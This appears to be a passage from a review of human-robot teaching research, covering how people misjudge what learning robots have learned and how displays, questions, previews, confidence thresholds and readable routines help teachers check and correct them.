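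The trainers understood that the robot varied its strokes partly at random, but they credited it with knowledge and talked about learning only as something humanlike. In fact, the algorithm used the ratings to adjust the numbers that described a stroke. If someone had moved the hole, a person who had learned the shot would have aimed differently, but this robot, which didn't use a camera to learn, would presumably have kept playing the old stroke.

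People also read humanlike goals into a robot's behaviour. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake. Some thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although it wasn't rewarded for safety. In a larger study, 34 people watched videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of learning. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants to learn where the obstacles were.

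Even so, these observers judged the robots' overall progress fairly well. They correctly rated the cleaner as the faster learner early on and the arm as the faster one later. People may therefore be able to tell that a robot is improving without knowing what it has learned.

Average ratings can also hide individual mistakes. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to the observers' comments and found that many observers equated learning with visible success. Some mistook exploration for random movement, or said the robot wasn't learning when it was making progress they couldn't see.

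The way such a robot learns explains why early progress is hard to see. For each move in each position, the cleaner stores an estimate Q of the reward that will follow. After a move, it updates the estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here r is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the next move, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Hilpert and colleagues simulated the cleaner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it reaches the exit for the first time, earning a reward of 1. Only its estimate for the final move changes, rising to 0.1. If it takes the same route again, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. On a route of 14 moves, the first move's estimate doesn't change until the 14th success, so someone watching could easily take the early successes for luck.

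At first, the simulated robot also made one move in ten at random so that it would keep exploring. At that rate, about 77% of 14-move runs include at least one random move, so a robot that knows the route can look as if it has forgotten it.

Misreadings like these can affect how people teach. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens analysed 204 answers from the same 34 observers about what they would do to help the robots. They used these to build a framework called TOSS, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. One observer noticed that the arm sometimes moved sharply sideways (the trigger), wanted it to be more precise (the objective) and would have encouraged shorter movements (the signal). The researchers classed this as coaching (the strategy). A teacher who mistakes exploration for a fault could take each of these steps sensibly and still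 correct behaviour that needed no correction.

Some observers wanted to give the robot facts, such as the location of the dirt. The cleaning robot couldn't use such statements because all it learned was a table of estimates. Hilpert and colleagues infer that people assume a robot has an internal model of the world to which they can add information. But other observers suggested fitting new sensors or rewriting the program, so some may have been suggesting improvements to the robot rather than misunderstanding how it worked. The observers also only watched videos, whereas someone teaching a real robot could notice that what they told it had no effect.

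### When a new lesson changes an old one

Even an accurate mental model of a robot can go out of date. Many robots learn by fitting one shared model to all their lessons, so a lesson about one object can change how they handle another. Suppose a simple robot lifts everything to the average height in its demonstrations. After two demonstrations with mugs at 10 cm, it lifts mugs to 10 cm. Its owner then shows it how to lift a tall jug to 25 cm. The average becomes 15 cm, so the robot starts lifting mugs too high. The owner has no reason to check the mugs, because the last lesson was about a jug.

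Real systems are more selective, but new teaching can still make them worse at something they could already do. Sena and Howard's robots rebuilt their model from all the demonstrations each time, so one bad demonstration could make them worse at positions they had already mastered. When the household robot in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiment retrained on new phrases, it could in principle have started rejecting a wording it used to accept.

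Explicit programs are less prone to this. Editing "wash the mug" won't affect "water the plants", though it will affect any routine that includes washing the mug.

Teachers may also misjudge when the robot learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, classify robots by when they update: never, once after a session, at intervals during it, or continuously. Teachers usually can't see the updates and have to infer them from the robot's behaviour, so they may notice one only when the behaviour has changed a lot. If a robot updates overnight, an owner who corrects it in the afternoon may wrongly conclude that the correction failed.

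Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 studies but didn't measure how often new lessons interfere with old ones. In the object-recognition experiment with the Fetch robot, trust fell when the robot forgot objects it had learned, which suggests that people mind such changes.

### What "ok" means

A robot's replies can also make it seem to have learned more than it has. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. After each movement, the robot said something like "alright", "ok" or "hmm" and asked for the next one. It then performed what it had learned so far. The researchers had programmed it to make one obvious mistake, either adding extra movements or leaving out most of a sequence.

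Eight of the 11 people thought the robot understood the dance fairly well until it made its first mistake. Five said its spoken replies had given them this impression. But the replies meant only that the robot had processed a movement, not that it had identified the right one or could perform it. Its sensor sometimes confused similar movements. Four people partly blamed their own demonstrations for the robot's failures.

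If a participant rejected three performances in a row, the robot began naming each movement it detected. Participants found this helpful, probably because it gave them something to check. But these 11 people were recalling their experience after seeing the robot fail, so they may have overstated how much they had believed it beforehand.

In the wall-building study, a researcher played the robot and made a stronger claim, saying "I have learned the concept" after a single example. Many of the teachers didn't simply accept this. One asked the robot "Is this a wall?", and several told it to build one.

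A robot can also seem to learn when it isn't learning. In some of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the robots followed a script, so teaching couldn't improve their later behaviour. Their gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing.

A robot's replies after a failure can be unhelpful. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, gives the example of a person who correctly says that a blue block is on a green block. The robot answers, "I don't see it." It can see both blocks, but it has learned to call them "small block" and "medium block". Given that reply, the person might reasonably think the robot's camera is faulty.

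Ramaraj argues that a teacher needs to know what the robot perceives, what it has learned before, and whether it can apply that knowledge to the objects in front of it. A reply such as "I don't see it" doesn't reveal which of these is the problem. In an experiment, people were significantly better at explaining failures that involved common words than failures that involved terms known only to the robot. Being able to question the robot or see a display of what it perceived helped them explain failures involving the robot's own terms. One teacher in the wall-building study had no such help. When the robot said "I cannot do that", the teacher asked why, and the robot repeated the sentence.

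### Scoring the mismatch

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure the gap between what people mean to teach and what a robot learns. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle with a three-by-three grid and 27 tokens, which differed in colour, shape and size. No colour, shape or size could appear twice in a row or column.

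People taught the robot over up to 25 rounds, showing it three tokens in each. Showing it three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and showing it three tokens of different colours taught it that colours must be unique. People had to work out for themselves that the robot learned this way. They also typed what they were trying to teach, in ten words or fewer. The robot never saw this text, but a language model compared the text with the list of concepts the robot could learn.

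The Mental Model Mismatch score for a round is

S = 1 − Σ M(c) · Learned(c) / N

M(c) is 1 if the person meant to teach concept c and 0 if not. Learned(c) is 1 if the robot learned it, and N is the number of concepts the robot learned in that round. The sum counts the concepts that the person meant to teach and the robot learned. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and a score of 1 means a complete mismatch. If the robot learns nothing, the score is set to 1.

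One of the paper's worked examples doesn't fit this formula. A person wants to teach unique shapes and unique colours, but the tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only unique colours. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, but the paper reports 0.5, which is what you get if you divide by the two concepts the person intended instead of the one the robot learned.

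The choice matters because each version misses a different error. Suppose someone wants to teach "small" and shows three small tokens: a red square, a blue triangle and a yellow circle. Under the game's rules, these tokens also teach "unique colours" and "unique shapes".

| What happened | Dividing by concepts learned | Dividing by concepts intended |
|---|---|---|
| Meant colours and shapes, taught only colours | 0 | 0.5 |
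| Meant "small", also taught colours and shapes | 0.67 | 0 |

The printed formula doesn't count concepts the person failed to teach, and the alternative doesn't count those they taught by accident. Dividing by the number of concepts that were intended, learned or both would account for both errors. The formula and the example don't match, so it is unclear which version the study used to produce its feedback.

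The feedback was also based on the average score over all rounds so far (lower was better), so each new round affected it less. If someone averaged 0.6 over 19 rounds, a perfect 20th round would lower the average only to 0.57, and a complete failure would raise it only to 0.62.

Richter and colleagues gave one group of 50 people this feedback. A second group heard only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and a third got neither. In all three groups, the robot filled in the grid after every fifth round to show what it could do. Judging by the percentages in the paper, people could teach the robot at most 13 concepts. They rated their understanding and frustration from 1 to 5.

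| Feedback | Concepts taught | Belief that they understood how the robot learns | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 10.52 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| Neither | 8.88 | 2.28 | 4.48 |

People who got the mismatch feedback taught significantly more than those who got neither kind (p = 0.003). Their lead over the second group is much less certain. It was barely significant in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

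The mismatch feedback may have helped by not rewarding people for accidentally teaching the wrong thing. If someone wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the robot still learns something. The simpler feedback would therefore be positive and might encourage them to do it again, whereas the mismatch score would be 1.

Richter and colleagues argue that the feedback also improved people's understanding, because that group taught concepts faster. But its members were no more likely to think they understood how the robot learned, and they found the feedback harder to understand than the second group did. From a score of 1, the person with the small tokens would know that the lesson had gone wrong, but not that the robot had learned "small". People may have learned which kinds of lesson earned good scores without working out why. The paper doesn't report whether the mismatch scores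 fell over the session.

Using the score on a household robot would be harder. The puzzle robot had a fixed list of concepts, and the software tracked exactly when the robot learned each one. A neural policy trained on demonstrations of washing a mug has no such list, so someone would have to find out what it had learned before comparing that with what its owner meant to teach.

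## How can a robot show its teacher what it has learned?

A robot can show what it has learned by attempting the task, asking questions, or displaying its plans and confidence. This can help teachers correct it faster and more accurately, if they understand what it is showing them. But each method reveals only part of what the robot has learned. An attempt or a displayed plan covers one situation at a time, and a robot that asks for help only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

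### Watching the robot or reading a signal

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit from explicit communication. In implicit communication, the teacher works out what the robot has learned by watching it attempt the task. If it carries a dirty mug straight to the rack, the teacher can infer that it hasn't learned to wash mugs first. In explicit communication, software extracts a signal from what the robot has learned and presents it to the teacher, for example by marking on a screen where the robot plans to put the mug.

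Implicit communication needs no extra equipment, and teachers can feel it as well as see it. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down towards the counter may feel it push back, which suggests that it hasn't learned to go lower. It also helps if the robot updates after every correction instead of learning from several at once, because the teacher can then see how it interpreted each one.

To make teaching more efficient, researchers often try to design robots that need fewer demonstrations and corrections, but a teacher who steps in less often sees less of what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues suggest that robots could sometimes choose behaviour that shows their progress as well as gathering information.

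### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

To find out whether explicit signals help, Habibian and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to fit the legs of a small wooden chair. The robot had already learned a little from a few expert examples. When it made a mistake, people could stop it and guide the arm to the right position, and the robot retrained on these corrections.

Each person taught the robot from scratch under each of three conditions. In one, they only watched the arm. In another, a computer screen showed the positions the robot planned to reach, in green if it was confident about them and red if it wasn't. In the third, an augmented-reality headset overlaid markers for these positions on the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband tightened when the arm neared a position the robot was unsure about.

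The robot estimated its confidence by training several neural networks on the same examples, each with different random starting weights. It moved to the average of the positions they predicted and treated a wide spread as uncertainty. Suppose three networks place a chair leg 10, 11 and 12 cm from the edge of the table. The average is 11 cm and the predictions are close together, so the marker is green. If they predict 2, 11 and 20 cm, the average is still 11 cm, but the marker is red. Someone who only watched the arm would see the same movement in both cases.

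With either kind of display, people always identified which leg the robot was trying to fit, but without one they got it wrong in 35% of trials. In one case, the robot was reaching for the left-most leg and the person moved its arm to the right-most one, so the correction taught the robot about a step it wasn't attempting. Robots taught with a display later positioned the parts more accurately, and those taught with the headset and wristband had the smallest errors.

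People also found it easier to tell what the robot was learning when they had a display. They trusted the robot significantly more with the screen than with no added signal. Average trust was also higher with the headset and wristband, but not significantly. Several people found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, which may have affected their ratings.

People may have trusted the robots taught with a display more because those robots had learned the task better, rather than because they could see what the robot had learned. The questionnaire asked whether they could trust the robot to do the task correctly by the end. The participants were also few and young (21 to 35), and eight had interacted with a robot before. Because the headset and wristband were used together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

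A green marker means only that the networks agree, and they can agree on a mistake because they all learned from the same lessons. If an owner never shows the robot how to turn off the tap, the networks may all agree on actions that leave it running.

A display can also distract people from the work. One participant disliked having to look away from the robot to watch the screen. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes an alternative in which inflatable bags wrapped around the robot's arm swell under the teacher's hands when the robot is unsure. His group's theoretical analysis suggests that such signals aren't worth the effort if they can improve performance only slightly or if people struggle to understand them.

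### Questions show what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also reveal gaps in its learning through the questions it asks. In active learning, the robot chooses which examples the teacher labels. For example, a robot that has seen its owner shelve one red mug might have learned any of four rules. It could then ask about a blue mug, and either answer would eliminate two of the rules. The question also shows the owner that the robot hasn't yet learned whether colour matters.

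Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, gave Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body, the ability to ask its teacher questions. People taught it to recognise pictures made from two paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Simon kept track of the rules that best fitted the examples so far and asked about a picture on which those rules disagreed most. It couldn't speak, so it asked by pointing at the shape to replace, looking towards a group of other shapes and lighting up its ears in the colour of the replacement.

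In a pilot study with nine people, seven saw these gestures, but five of them didn't realise that Simon was asking about particular shapes. One interpretation was that its ears flashed red when it was angry. The table shows how well Simon learned, using a score that counts both the pictures it wrongly accepted and those it wrongly rejected.

| Teachers | Number of people | Accuracy score | Teaching time |
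|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

These groups are far too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a confusing signal can be worse than no signal. About 30% of the examples from people who misread the questions taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% of the examples from people who saw no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that people who misread the questions stopped keeping track of their examples because Simon seemed to be doing it for them.

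One teacher followed all of Simon's suggestions and taught the robot all four pictures perfectly. He was still sceptical when it stopped asking questions, and tested it. That was sensible, because a robot can ask only about distinctions it can represent. If its rules cover only colour and shape, it will never ask whether a mug is clean, even if its owner wants only clean mugs on the shelf.

The other teacher who understood the questions sometimes wanted to "disobey" them. Robots can leave people more control by asking less often. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared a robot that asked a question every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that asked only when explicitly invited. According to *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, they found constant questions undesirable and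 proposed letting the teacher trigger the questions.

The kind of question matters too. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes label, demonstration and feature queries. With the mugs, a label query might be "Should I shelve this blue mug?", a demonstration query "Can you show me what to do with this bowl?" and a feature query "Does the colour matter?" The feature query should be especially helpful to a teacher, because it names a detail the robot is considering. A teacher who hears only the label query has to work out that the robot is asking about colour rather than, say, size.

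A badly chosen question can make a robot seem more confused than it is. Suppose it knows where plates go but not how high to carry them. If it asks by showing its owner two options that differ in height but both put the plate in the wrong place, the owner may start teaching it where plates go. Habibian and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, in which the robot chooses options that differ only in what it is unsure about and are correct in what it already knows.

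### Looking towards the next move

A robot can continually indicate what it would do next, instead of waiting until it has a question. If it looks at the sink while its owner is carrying a mug to the dishwasher, the owner can tell that it would have washed the mug by hand. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of feedback in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, using a virtual character and a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot that signaled with its gaze. They found that the feedback could improve people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do.

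A robot's glance toward the place it will act next can expose a mistake even when the robot is confident, which a question or a red marker can't. But a glance at the sink doesn't show why the robot would go there. The robot might have learned that all mugs go in the sink, or only red ones. The glance also shows only the next action, and Simon's teachers showed how easily people can misread a robot's gaze if nobody has explained it.

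### Showing what the robot saw and heard

Sometimes a robot fails because it misunderstood the command, even though it can do the job. In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency*, Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak built a display to help people notice such misunderstandings. Their PR2 robot took commands to pick up objects, put them down and clean surfaces. It interpreted each command using the spoken words, where the person was pointing and what was in the room.

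For each possible command, the robot estimated how well the words and the pointing matched it. Suppose someone points and says "pick up the cup" when there is a red cup and a green one. The words fit both cups equally well. If someone who means the red cup is twice as likely to point in that direction as someone who means the green one, the robot estimates the odds at two to one in favor of the red cup and chooses it.

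Twenty people each gave the robot the same 15 commands in three sessions. The robot always repeated its interpretation aloud, pointed at the object and looked at it. In two of the sessions, people also had a display, either on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset. The display showed the objects the robot had detected, the exact words it had heard, where it thought the person was pointing and the command it had inferred. One participant learned from the display that the robot had heard "dust" as "does" and so had missed the verb.

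With the screen, people's commands were significantly more accurate, took less time and used fewer words. Pointing helped the robot identify the target in about 10% of commands without a display, 30% with the screen and 50% with the headset, which let people point by turning their heads. More than half the participants also began using the labels the robot gave to objects, as in "Pick up object 72".

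These gains didn't last when the researchers removed the display for the final five commands of each session. People may have relied on the display to check each command without learning much about the robot's limits, though ten commands may also have been too few to learn from. Everyone did the session without a display first, so practice may have helped them in the later sessions. Perlmutter and colleagues adjusted for this statistically by assuming that people improved by the same percentage from each session to the next.

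People rated their understanding of the robot about as highly without a display as with one, which suggests that they can't easily tell when they need one. Of the 20 people, 11 liked the screen best, but eight preferred no display.

Nobody had taught this robot anything, so the display showed how it interpreted commands, not what it had learned. A similar display could have helped people who used Karamcheti and colleagues' simulated household robot. If the display had shown that the robot matched "clean the plate" with the taught phrase "wash the mug", or found no match, users would have known whether the wording was the problem. They would still have needed to see the routine's steps to find out whether it suited plates.

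### Previewing a motion before the robot makes it

Previews let a teacher catch a mistake before it does any damage. *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning* (Diehl, Plopski and colleagues, 2020) presents a system for checking a taught routine without having the real robot perform it. The system showed a virtual robot doing the job in the real room and described each action as it happened. The team tested three designs with 18 people to see how well each helped them detect errors.

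An ordinary computer simulation can also preview a routine, but designers must first model the whole room. Augmented reality avoids this because the teacher sees the real sink and counter. According to Habibian and colleagues, a flat screen's lack of depth and fixed viewpoint can also cause people to misjudge what a robot has learned.

A newer system lets people preview and correct a neural policy without a robot present. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPocket*, attached a smartphone to a handheld gripper shaped like the robot's own. The user points the phone at a real scene, and it sends camera images to a server that runs the policy. The policy's predicted path appears on the phone in less than 150 milliseconds, drawn as a trail of virtual coins. If the coins lead to the wrong object, the user records the right movement with the gripper. The server retrains the policy, and the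 user can preview the updated version within minutes.

In a block-sorting task, Fang and colleagues started with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations and added 50 corrections. The corrected policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for one that people corrected while a real robot was running it. Each policy had only 20 trials, so that difference could easily be chance, but the first policy's corrections were faster, averaging 56 seconds each instead of 92. In a separate comparison, users who could ask for a new prediction at any time took 39 seconds per correction, compared with 76 for users who followed the predicted path until something went wrong. The resulting policies scored about the same.

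Previews can also help people avoid giving harmful corrections. In a towel-folding task, an expert watched videos of the robot failing and then recorded corrections, but these lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.50. With corrections from people who used the live preview, the score rose to 0.88. These scores measure the robot's performance, not whether people trusted it more.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) also aims to let people intervene before a robot fails, in this case by learning from their preferences. In the experiments, the researchers combined the original demonstrations with just five correction episodes.

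A trail of coins shows where the gripper would go, but not whether it would hold a wet mug firmly or splash water over the counter. It also covers only the scene in front of the camera. An owner who previews the robot washing a mug still doesn't know what it would do with a pan, and may not think to check.

### The few situations where a mistake matters most

People can't preview what a robot will do in every situation, so it helps to choose the most important ones. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people what a robot would do in its critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most. For example, a self-driving car can safely speed up or slow down a little on an empty motorway, but being behind a car that brakes hard is a critical state because it has to slow down at once.

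Their main method uses the robot's own estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in situation s. A situation is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Here t is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose a robot carrying a mug across an empty counter rates its four moves at 10, 9, 9 and 8. The best is 1 point above the average of 9. As the robot lowers the mug onto the rack, it rates its moves at 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the best is 7 points above the average of 3. If t is 5, only the second situation is critical.

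If these estimates aren't available, the robot can use its policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible actions. Low entropy means that it strongly prefers a few actions. This method works best if training has encouraged the robot to act randomly where its choice makes little difference. Otherwise it may always choose the same action in a given situation, even when others would work as well, and every situation will look critical.

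The researchers first tested how people react to mistakes in a set of critical states. They showed 72 people examples from the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. People trusted the player significantly less if one example showed it moving the wrong way. Their trust didn't fall significantly if the set left out an important situation or included an unimportant one. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong move because people have to think of the missing situation themselves.

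A second experiment used two simulated self-driving cars, one trained for longer than the other. The better car crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse car also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each car, a minute of each car's driving, or each car's actions in randomly chosen situations. They then said whether they would take control in various situations. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse car. Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better car, but not significantly.

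Critical states help people find wrong actions, but the robot chooses them based on what it has learned. If it hasn't learned that leaving the tap running is bad, it will rate turning the tap off and leaving it on about equally. The moment when it should turn off the tap then won't count as critical, so the owner won't see it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people need to know the task well and work out for themselves what the robot may have missed.

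### When should a robot ask instead of acting?

Robots that use large language models can find a plausible plan for almost any request, so they need a way to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that links this decision to a target success rate. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability of being right.

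These probabilities may be inaccurate, so the robot needs a threshold based on real results. The researchers collected 400 example requests, labelled the right answer to each and recorded the probability the model had given that answer. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold so that 341 of the 400 right answers reach it (85% of 401, rounded up). But the researchers set it slightly lower to allow for an unlucky set of examples, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

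For a new request, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries out that option. Otherwise, it asks the user. With a threshold of 0.3, it would act if it gave the plastic bowl a probability of 0.9 and the metal bowl 0.05, but ask if it gave them 0.5 and 0.4. The user sees which options the robot kept, but not why it gave them high enough probabilities.

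This technique, called conformal prediction, provides a statistical guarantee:

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the error rate the user will accept, such as 15%. If people always answer the robot's questions correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, it will complete at least 85% of tasks. This also requires that the example requests and the new ones come from the same mix of situations, and that the text the model receives describes the objects correctly.

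The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not how well it carries that action out, so it can still drop a bowl, for example. In tests with a real kitchen robot and an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. It ended up with the right plan 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks. Without help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks.

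The 85% is also an average over all requests, so a robot can meet the target while doing much worse with pans than with mugs.

The 85% guarantee covers all requests, including those where the robot asks first, so the robot may be right less often when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks a question on 67 of 100 requests and acts immediately on the other 33. If its questions always led to the right action, it could get 15 of those 33 wrong, or 45%, and still meet the target. This is an invented worst case, but it shows why an owner shouldn't assume that a robot that doesn't ask is at least 85% likely to be right. Karamcheti and colleagues instead chose a threshold for their household robot that was meant to make 90% of the commands it accepted correct.

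A robot with a weaker language model can meet the same target for correct plans by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters whatever the options were. The robot still reached the target, but it needed help with 86% of requests. The method doesn't require a model's probabilities to be accurate, so it can also work with newer models that provide them. With a better model, the robot should mostly just ask fewer questions.

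The guarantee doesn't cover a neural policy that controls the robot's movements. A robot with such a policy can ask questions when several networks disagree, as Habibian and colleagues describe, but it can then miss errors on which the networks agree.

Teaching also makes the guarantee harder to maintain. After teaching the robot "wash the mug", an owner may start making requests that weren't among the original examples, so the old threshold may no longer meet the target. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that a household robot could collect examples by asking its user what they really meant, but an owner is unlikely to answer hundreds of questions after every lesson.

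## Can users read and correct a learned routine?

People can often spot and fix a misunderstanding if the system shows them how it interpreted their instructions in a form they already know. In one small study, users of a phone assistant noticed 57 of 60 misunderstandings and fixed all 57. A readable routine can also help an owner find a missing step or a rule that is too broad, but it can't show whether the robot will recognise the right mug or move its arm safely. Researchers have found patterns inside neural policies that correspond to properties such as speed, and have changed robots' behaviour by altering them, but these methods are still far from showing an owner how the robot will wash a mug.

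### One routine written three ways

Suppose an owner teaches a robot to wash a mug and put it on a small rack. The robot stores the mug as a blank that other objects can fill, but it stores the rack as a fixed place. When the owner says "wash the pan", the robot puts the pan on the rack, and the pan falls off. The owner wants mugs to go on the rack and everything else on a mat.

The simplest readable form of this routine is a list of steps with a blank for the object:

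```
wash OBJECT
1. pick up OBJECT
2. hold OBJECT under the tap
3. turn on the tap
4. turn off the tap
5. put OBJECT on the rack
```

The owner can find the error by reading down the list with a pan in mind until they reach step 5, which doesn't make sense for a pan. Fixing it is harder, because a plain list has no branches and can't express "the rack for mugs, the mat for everything else". They could replace "the rack" with a second blank, but would then have to name a place in every command. They could also make a separate list for pans, but would then have to remember to make any shared change, such as adding soap, in both lists.

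A behaviour tree can. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees in Robotics*, describe how these trees work. The software repeatedly runs through the tree from the top, and each part it reaches reports success, failure or that it is still running. A Sequence runs its parts in order and fails if any of them fails. A Fallback tries its parts in order until one succeeds. The corrected routine might look like this:

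```
Sequence
  pick up OBJECT
  hold OBJECT under the tap
  turn on the tap
  turn off the tap
  Fallback
    Sequence
      is OBJECT a mug?
      put OBJECT on the rack
    put OBJECT on the mat
```

(A real tree would also need checks to stop it repeating finished steps.) With a pan, the check "is OBJECT a mug?" fails, so the Fallback moves on to the mat. If the rack is full, putting a mug on it also fails, so the mug goes on the mat too, which the owner may not have planned.

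The owner could run the tree in a simulation to find the original error. Styrud and colleagues' editor, BETR-GUI, gives each part a green border if it succeeded, red if it failed, yellow if it is still running and grey if the robot never reached it. If the robot detects that it can't place the pan, the last step turns red and the owner knows where to look. If the pan falls only after the robot lets go, the step may turn green. *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018) concluded that behaviour trees could be the basis of a highly usable visual programming language.

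The corrected routine can also be a short program:

```
def wash(obj):
    pick_up(obj)
    hold_under(obj, tap)
    turn_on(tap)
    turn_off(tap)
    if is_mug(obj):
        put(obj, rack)
    else:
        put(obj, mat)
```

The faulty version ended with `put(obj, rack)` in place of the last four lines. A programmer would see that `obj` stands for any object while `rack` is always the same rack, but to someone who has never programmed, both are just words in brackets. The owner could ask a language model to make the change but would still have to check that it had made the right one.

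All of these corrected versions would still let the robot wash a book. An owner reading the routine won't notice this unless they happen to think of books. The Pong experiment by Huang and colleagues suggested that omissions are harder to spot than wrong steps.

### Correct steps, wrong result

A robot can also fail when every step of its routine is right. It may choose the wrong routine for a command, mistake one object for another or carry out a step badly. The owner can't tell which of these happened by reading the routine, so they need other information to find the fault.

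| What goes wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the phrase to a routine | "Rinse the mug" starts the routine for watering plants | The name of the chosen routine |
| Perception | The robot takes the sugar bowl for the mug | A camera image with the chosen object marked |
| Physical execution | The wet mug slips out of the gripper | A trial, or sometimes a simulation |

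An owner who can see only the steps may try to fix the wrong thing. If the robot picks up the sugar bowl by mistake, rewriting the step "pick up OBJECT" won't help and could break a routine that worked.

### Phone assistants that show what they understood

Phone assistants are easier to check than robots because most of what they do already appears on a screen. *SUGILITE* (Li, Azaria and Myers) describes an assistant of the same name that people teach by doing a task in ordinary phone apps. If someone says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and the assistant doesn't know how, they tap through the order in the Starbucks app while the assistant records the steps. The software matches "iced cappuccino" to the label on an item they tapped and replaces that item with a blank. Other drinks in the same menu can fill the blank, so the person can then order a latte without teaching the assistant again.

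Taps are often ambiguous. As Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021) explain in *Demonstration + Natural Language*, someone who taps a restaurant in a list might want the one with the most reviews, the cheapest steakhouse or the one offering 1,000 bonus points. SUGILITE asks the person to explain their choice, then highlights the tapped restaurant in red and, in yellow, any others that fit the explanation. If "the steakhouse" also highlights two other restaurants, the person can add "cheapest".

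This display addresses the problem of the red mug, where one demonstration fits several rules, by showing people what else their rule would pick out before they finish teaching it. A household robot could do something similar by highlighting everything on the table that it would treat as a mug. People would need to be able to explain their choices, as the 45 people in a preliminary SUGILITE study generally could.

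SUGILITE also asks before it reuses an old lesson in a new setting. Suppose someone has taught it that the weather is hot above 85°F, and then says, "If the oven is hot, start the cook timer." SUGILITE asks whether "hot" means the same thing here, and the person can say no and set the limit at 400°F. The household robot in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiment had no such check, so it would have treated a table the same way as a spoon.

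In laboratory studies, people with little programming experience taught SUGILITE to do common jobs such as ordering pizza and checking sports scores. Teaching took three to six times as long as doing the job by hand, so a routine must be used at least three to six times to make up for the time spent teaching it. SUGILITE can't learn loops, such as ordering one of every drink on a menu, and its routines can stop working when an app's screens change.

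An assistant taught a routine once also has only one example of how people might ask for it, so it often misunderstands other wordings. In *Multi-Modal Repairs of Conversational Breakdowns in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Li, Chen and colleagues describe SOVITE, an addition to SUGILITE that helps people catch these mistakes. Before acting, SOVITE shows a screenshot from the app it is about to use, highlights the details it has filled in and asks if they are correct. If it has chosen "Espresso" instead of "Iced Espresso", the person drags the highlight to the right item. If it has chosen the wrong app, they name the right one or open the right screen.

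Ten people each judged seven of SOVITE's interpretations, six of which were wrong. They all recognised the correct one, and together they noticed and fixed 57 of the 60 errors. Two of the three missed errors were in a request for an Uber ride, where SOVITE had swapped the starting point and the destination. One person who missed the swap hadn't expected that kind of error, so they had checked that the right screen was showing but not the order of the addresses.

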